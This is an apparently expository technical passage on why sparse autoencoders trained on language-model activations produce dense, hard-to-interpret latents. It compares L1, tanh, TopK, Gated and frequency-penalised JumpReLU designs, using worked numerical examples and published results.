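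There is little direct evidence that multi-dimensional features explain dense latents. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents and found few interpretable multi-dimensional features beyond those for days, months and years. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

The weekday circle may represent only the seven days, not continuous time. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activation towards the next day, which suggested that the circle also represents times between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and unrelated phrases such as "notably dusty" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day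 changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most, while a step of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states, with nothing meaningful in between. If so, one latent per day describes the days of the week well. They did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for which single latents could still be misleading.

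### Noisy sums of sparse features

Some dense latents may be the noisy mixtures that Sun and colleagues suspect, like the earlier example of 50 rare features whose directions share a common component. The examples that activate such a latent would have little in common, so an accurate label would have to be a long list. If the 50 features are independent and contribute equally, each accounts for 2% of the variation in the latent's activation, and a description of just one would have a correlation of only √0.02 ≈ 0.14 with that activation.

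Some dense latents may be hard to label because training uses them to reduce small errors from many different features, which is easier when more latents can be active at once. An Anthropic comparison from June 2024 is consistent with this. A TopK SAE with k = 100 had dozens of latents that fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. But these latents could also represent real dense signals that are too weak to be among the top k at a lower k, and the comparison does not rule this out.

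If these latents are noisy sums, longer training does not break them up. In the TopK SAEs of Sun and colleagues, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps. This suggests that the latents are not temporary noise, but a sum that reduces the training loss could be as stable as a real feature.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

A low autointerp score is compatible with all five explanations, so telling them apart requires other tests. For context-binding latents, researchers could write many documents about the same two topics and vary one property at a time, such as which topic comes first or which gets more attention. If the same property always determined which latent fires, that property would be the missing label. If each latent stayed with one topic within a document, but no such property predicted the assignment across documents, a register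 would be the more likely explanation.

For latents that act on the output, a test already exists for whether a latent works through normalisation. If it does, removing its direction should change the entropy of the prediction, and fixing the normalisation scale should remove most of that change. The test could be run on dense latents at any layer, although in earlier layers the signal could also affect the prediction by other routes.

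To separate arbitrary directions from multi-dimensional features, researchers could measure how much one coordinate of a dense plane reveals about the other at every rotation. Engels and colleagues use the lowest value over all rotations as a measure of whether a feature splits into independent parts. There are three possible outcomes:

| Shared information between the coordinates | Interpretation |
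|---|---|
| Zero at particular rotations only | Two independent signals, whose directions the SAE may have missed |
| Zero at every rotation | Gaussian signals with equal spread, whose directions the data cannot determine |
| Above zero at every rotation | Signals that depend on each other, possibly a multi-dimensional feature |

The last outcome could also come from signals that are active at different times, since these depend on each other too, so that possibility needs to be checked. An intervention like the one on the weekday circle would then show whether the model uses the plane as a unit.

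A wider SAE can help show whether a dense latent is a noisy sum of sparse features or a real dense feature. If the wider SAE has separate latents for the suspected sparse features, a noisy sum should be mostly inactive on tokens where none of them is present, while a real dense feature should keep firing. This test works only if the wider SAE has found most of those sparse features, and Sun and colleagues describe distinguishing the two cases as an open challenge.

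The proposed classes, including context-binding and nullspace latents, explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Coverage is better at layer 25, where nullspace latents and latents for the next token's first letter together account for up to 60%, depending on how much the two classes overlap. The largest gaps are therefore probably in earlier layers. Most of these classifications come from a single language model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer, so the proportions could differ for other models or settings.

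## Whether a stronger or different penalty removes dense latents

Suppose that a language model's activations vary along one direction on every token, and that the values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An SAE can represent this signal with an antipodal pair of latents. Under an L1 penalty, each latent fires only when the signal exceeds λ/2 on its side, and its activation is then λ/2 too low. Raising λ makes both latents fire less often:

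| λ | Each latent fires on | Share of the signal's variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 42% of tokens | 4% |
| 2 | 16% | 52% |
| 2.6 | just under 10% | 69% |
| 4 | 2% | 92% |

At λ = 2.6, neither latent counts as dense any more. The signal is still in the language model, but the SAE now misses most of it. Counting only dense latents would show two fewer of them without revealing this loss.

The loss of 52% at λ = 2 has two parts. Neither latent fires on 68% of tokens, which account for 20% of the variance. On the other 32%, one latent fires, but its activation is 1 below the true value. The resulting squared error of 1 per token amounts to 32% of the variance. A hard threshold avoids this second part because it leaves activations above the cut-off unchanged. At the same firing frequency of 16%, it loses only 20% of the variance.

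Shrinkage matters much less for a strong, rare feature. At λ = 2, it lowers the activation of a feature of strength 5 by 1, and the resulting squared error is (1/5)² = 4% of the feature's squared strength. Removing shrinkage therefore removes an error of 4% for the rare feature, compared with 32% for the dense signal. This is one reason to expect more dense latents from TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, which shrink activations little or not at all.

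The outcome also depends on how strong the signal is. At λ = 4, a signal with a standard deviation of 10 behaves exactly like the original signal at λ = 0.4, so each latent still fires on 42% of tokens and the SAE loses only 4% of the variance.

### The tanh penalty

Anthropic ran into dense latents in February 2024, when its interpretability team tried to get rid of shrinkage by changing the penalty. For a latent with activation f, the new penalty was

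$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf).$$

The tanh function rises steadily near zero and then levels off at 1. With A = B = 1, the cost compares with an L1 penalty at λ = 1 as follows:

| Activation | L1 cost | Tanh cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

The L1 and tanh penalties push a latent on the edge of firing towards zero with equal strength. Once the latent fires strongly, the tanh penalty is almost flat, so shrinking the activation further barely reduces the penalty.

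The new SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to frequent latents, of which there were many more than under an L1 penalty. The most frequent ones fired on more than 10% of tokens. The team varied A and B over a wide range and tried several small changes to the SAE's design, but neither solved the problem.

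The L1 penalty may suppress dense latents because it keeps pushing down on strong activations, where the tanh penalty no longer does. If only the total pressure towards lower activations mattered, a large enough tanh penalty would also remove dense latents, but it did not. The team had no good alternative theory and set the method aside.

The result is less surprising if some of those latents activated strongly. A tanh penalty adds at most A/B to the loss each time a latent fires, so it acts much like a fixed penalty on each active latent. Increasing it removes latents with weak activations first, however often they fire, and a strong dense latent can remain after thousands of weaker, rarer ones are gone. The team did not publish the latents' typical activation strengths, so this explanation is a guess.

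### Counting dense latents by design

In June 2024, Anthropic compared L1 SAEs with the new TopK and Gated designs, partly to find out whether their better reconstructions came at the same price. Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly counted how many latents fired on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of tokens:

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
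| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Cunningham and Conerly concluded that TopK and Gated SAEs both have more dense latents than the L1 SAE. The TopK SAE has more at both cut-offs, even with k = 20, where it has only about half as many active latents per token as the L1 SAE. The Gated SAE has more only at the lower cut-off. At the higher cut-off, 8 of its latents fire on more than 1% of tokens, compared with 13 in the L1 SAE.

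More than half of the L1 SAE's activity comes from latents that fire on fewer than one token in a thousand. Its L0 is 38, but its 13 most frequent latents can contribute at most 13 of that, and the 347 that fire on between 0.1% and 1% of tokens can contribute at most 3.5. The table's cut-offs of 0.1% and 1% are both well below 10%, so it shows how the designs distribute activity in general but gives little information about the densest latents.

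Cunningham and Conerly then rated the interpretability of 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from. They gave each latent one score from 1 to 5 for how consistent its examples were and another for how complex its meaning was, from a single token to an abstract theme. They found no discernible difference between the designs. They excluded the weakest activations because these look different in TopK and Gated SAEs and would have revealed the design. The test therefore could not detect a difference that appears only in weak activations, which may be common in dense latents.

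Automated scores for 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs gave similar results. A Gated SAE and a TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as an L1 SAE that was sparser and reconstructed activations far less accurately. Cunningham and Conerly warn that the newer designs have fewer weak activations, which may make their latents easier to predict.

They also examined the most frequent latents, which did not seem to be a problem in a TopK SAE with k = 20 and 256,000 latents, trained on an 18-layer model. But the SAE with k = 100 had dozens of dense latents that seemed largely uninterpretable. Some SAEs with high k had several latents that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens without a clear explanation.

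Cunningham and Conerly advised using a low k. TopK and Gated SAEs reconstruct better than L1 SAEs at any given L0, so researchers can make them sparser without worse reconstruction. Cunningham and Conerly also softened the earlier verdict on the tanh penalty, suggesting that its dense latents might have been less of a problem in a wide, sparse SAE.

The extra dense latents at k = 100 may have tracked weak dense signals, as in the Gaussian example. If so, choosing k = 20 moved those signals into the reconstruction error, where nobody would try to label them.

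### Dense latents that survive a change in sparsity

Some dense latents remain at every sparsity level tried so far. Sun and colleagues compared SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents aligned with the first principal component appeared in every SAE, including the sparsest, and wider or less sparse SAEs did not have significantly more of them.

This matches the Gaussian example's prediction for the strongest dense signal. It also fits the JumpReLU results of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in which the share of latents above 10% fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. A pair of latents for the first principal component can remain while dozens of weaker dense latents drop below the cut-off. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, that pair makes up about 0.01%, so it would barely show on a graph of the share of dense latents.

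Longer training does not remove dense latents either, since their number settles early and then stays the same.

### A penalty on firing frequency

Standard sparsity penalties limit total activity but not how it is divided among latents, so they put no special pressure on dense ones.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith changed this for JumpReLU SAEs, in work that Smith and colleagues published with their results on detecting harmful requests. With $\omega_i$ for the fraction of tokens in a batch on which latent i fires, their quadratic-frequency penalty is

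$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\omega_i\left(1+\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right).$$

The first part is the usual count of active latents. The second grows with the square of the frequency, and the constant $\omega_0$ sets where it takes over. With $\omega_0$ = 0.1, one dense latent costs far more than fifty rare latents with the same total activity:

| | Usual penalty (in units of λ) | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
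|---|---|---|
| One latent on 50% of tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3.0 |
| Fifty latents on 1% each | 0.5 | 50 × 0.01 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55 |

The marginal penalty for a latent firing more often is λ(1 + 2ω/ω₀), which is 1.2λ for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, 3λ at 10% and 11λ at 50%. Each additional firing of a frequent latent must therefore improve reconstruction much more to offset the penalty, while rare latents are almost unaffected.

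Penalizing only the square of the frequency would have been simpler. The researchers point out that this would barely penalize very rare latents and heavily penalize common ones, so training would push all the frequencies towards the average. The linear term keeps penalizing rare latents and preserves the lower end of the distribution.

The new penalty can make the SAE lose more of a real dense signal, as the Gaussian example shows. With a hard threshold and a penalty of λ = 1 per firing, each latent of the pair fires on 16% of tokens and the SAE loses 20% of the variance. Adding the quadratic term with ω₀ = 0.1 raises the threshold from 1 to about 1.5. Each latent then fires on only 6.5% of tokens, which is below the 10% limit, but the SAE loses 49% of the variance.

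#### Results on Gemma 2 9B

The researchers tried the penalty with ω₀ set to 0.1 and 0.01, and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty removed most latents with activation frequencies above 10%. The rest of the frequency distribution kept its shape, especially with ω₀ = 0.1. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

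Gated and TopK SAEs had slightly higher unweighted average interpretability scores than the JumpReLU variants. When the average was weighted by frequency, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs scored highest at low L0. The new penalty's benefit is modest, and the team describes its overall effect on interpretability as neutral to positive.

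The penalty raised reconstruction error only slightly, so the SAE probably still represents the strongest dense signals, such as the first principal component, either with the remaining frequent latents or by splitting them across rarer ones. Discarding those signals would probably have raised the error noticeably.

### Removing a dense latent or splitting it

The second possibility is the main objection to the penalty. Suppose a dense signal, such as whether a sentence is near its end, is present at strength 1 on half of all tokens, and the text covers fifty equally common topics. The SAE could replace the dense latent with fifty latents that write the same direction but each fire within only one topic. Each would fire on 1% of tokens, which would reduce the penalty from 3.0λ to 0.55λ without changing the reconstruction.

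An encoder can do this easily. Suppose legal text always has strength 3 along its own direction. A latent that sums the strengths along the two directions, with a bias of −3, gets 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 for legal text with the signal, 0 for legal text without it, and a negative value for the signal outside legal text. It therefore fires only when both are present.

This rearrangement does not lower the usual penalty on active latents, so training does not favor it. That may be why the ten most frequent latents in Anthropic's 30-million-latent transcoder did not split, despite the dictionary's size. The quadratic-frequency penalty directly encourages splitting them.

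Splitting can also raise interpretability scores. The examples for the legal latent would all come from legal text, so a language model would probably label it "legal text". That label would score well on a test of whether the latent fires somewhere in a passage, because most legal passages contain at least one token near the end of a sentence. The label would still be wrong about the latent's output. With fifty such latents, the frequency-weighted score could rise even though the dictionary had moved further from the language model's own features.

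A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the report that introduces the penalty, objected that frequent latents might be the axes of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature. They would then look uninterpretable at first, and splitting them into rarer latents could improve the scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model.

The commenter also questioned the principle behind the penalty. The standard sparsity penalty is related to description length, the amount of information needed to specify an activation vector, but the commenter did not see why the spread of firing frequencies should matter. Taken literally, description length even favors the dense latent, because it takes 1 bit per token to specify whether a latent that fires half the time is active, and about 3.8 bits to specify which of fifty topic latents is active, if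 any.

The researchers largely accepted the criticism, replying that pathological splitting was plausible and that they were sharing a proof of concept. But they defended using training methods without a theoretical basis, since such methods have a long record of working well in machine learning when the evaluation measures the right thing. The commenter answered that autointerp scores do not reliably measure the right thing, and the fifty topic latents are an example of how the scores could fail.

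The original report already raised most of these doubts. It left open whether frequent latents should be removed at all, since some might be pathological and others legitimate, in which case a penalty based only on frequency would be too crude. It also warned that the penalty might be "sweeping the problem under the rug" by splitting latents into equally uninterpretable ones, and that Gated SAEs might do the same. It included no tests of the new SAEs on steering or probing.

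Anthropic's Gated SAE has only 8 latents with frequencies above 1% but nearly 5,000 above 0.1%. Either splitting or many ordinary features of medium frequency would produce this kind of distribution, so the counts cannot show whether splitting occurred.

Sun and colleagues are more critical of removing dense latents with ad hoc penalties. They want methods that can find both sparse and dense features, such as SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. Rajamanoharan is an author of both papers, so the disagreement does not divide the field into two camps.

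#### How to tell the difference

Researchers could test for splitting by training an ordinary SAE and one with the frequency penalty on the same activations. The ordinary SAE's dense latents identify a small subspace, and researchers could then check whether and how the other SAE reconstructs the part of each activation vector that lies in it.

If the penalty splits dense latents, many latents in the second SAE should write in nearly the same direction but fire on different tokens, and their summed contributions should match those of the original dense latent. If the penalty discards the signal, the sum should be smaller and the missing part should appear in the reconstruction error. For a known signal such as sentence position, a linear probe on the error could confirm this.

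A third possibility is that the dense latent was a noisy sum of sparse features, which the penalty has separated properly. If so, the new latents should have clearly different decoder directions, and many should also appear in a wider SAE trained without the penalty.

A comparison of dense latents between SAEs trained with different penalties should use the whole subspace those latents span instead of matching individual latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the individual latents differ even between two SAEs trained in the same way.

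Interventions would provide stronger evidence. One pair of dense latents tracks Gemma 2 2B's uncertainty, and removing it makes the model's predictions more confident. If the frequency penalty had split this pair into fifty latents, removing all fifty together should also make predictions more confident, while removing any one should matter only in some contexts. This would show that a single function had been split among the fifty latents, even if each had a convincing label.

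The remove-and-retrain experiment could also show why the frequency penalty reduces reconstruction accuracy. If the reason is that the penalty suppresses real dense signals, it should barely reduce accuracy on activations with the dense subspace removed.

### What recent releases do about dense latents

Google DeepMind adopted a frequency penalty for its next major SAE release, Gemma Scope 2, despite the open questions. The SAEs cover every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with target L0 values from 10 to 150.

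With an aggressive version of the frequency penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all latents with a frequency above 10%, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 51 million tokens). Among the remaining latents, the more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable in the four layers of Gemma 3 1B that they show.

Gemma Scope 2 also combines the frequency penalty with Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had not yet tried. The two partly conflict, because the smallest dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE have to reconstruct every token with few latents. This favors general latents that fire often, which the frequency penalty discourages. The evaluation covers reconstruction, firing frequencies and interpretability scores, but it does not trace what happened to the signals that dense latents carried. A researcher who looks in Gemma 3 for the position or uncertainty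 latents found in Gemma 2 might find them split across several latents, or not find them at all.

The same release contains a different way to handle dense signals, although its authors add it for another purpose. Some of its transcoders add a skip connection from the MLP's input x:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

The last term is an ordinary linear map with no sparsity penalty. It can carry the linear part of the layer's computation, including signals present on every token, so the transcoder does not need latents for them. Adding it improved reconstruction at the same L0. An SAE cannot use a full skip connection, because its target is its own input and the map would copy it. A skip connection limited to a few dimensions would be close to the reserved space for dense signals that Sun and colleagues propose. The signals in that space would still need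 an explanation, but the SAE would no longer have to represent them with latents meant to be sparse.

Most other recipes do not penalize firing frequency directly. Anthropic returned to a tanh penalty in January 2025, in a JumpReLU SAE. When a latent's decoder vector has length one, its penalty is proportional to tanh(4f), where f is the latent's activation. This reaches 96% of its maximum at an activation of 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 1, so for most activations the penalty is practically a count of active latents. A count is the same whether one dense latent fires or fifty rare ones fire equally often in total. The team did not report how many dense latents the recipe produces, so it is unclear whether the 2024 problem went away or just seemed less important to them.

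According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, outside researchers usually chose BatchTopK in 2025. The post reports that JumpReLU SAEs trained with DeepMind's original method often needed about two billion tokens, and that L0 barely responded to the penalty for the first billion. L0 responds much sooner with Anthropic's version, which the SAELens software library now includes.

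The post also reports that on artificial data, L1 SAEs settle at the true L0 over a wide range of λ, and do so more consistently than Anthropic's JumpReLU SAEs. The threshold formula suggests that this is because, when a feature is either absent or present at strength 1, every threshold between the background noise and 1 makes the latent fire on the same tokens. A dense signal with a Gaussian distribution has no such gap, and its latents fired on 42%, 16% or 2% of tokens depending on λ. None of these is correct, because the signal is present on every token.

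The Qwen-Scope release for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models uses TopK SAEs with k = 50 or 100, according to the summary *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*. Anthropic found dozens of dense latents in its own model at k = 100, so similar latents may well exist in these SAEs. If one researcher used the public SAEs to study dense signals in Gemma 3 and another did the same in Qwen3, they could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how common these signals are, only because the SAEs were trained differently.
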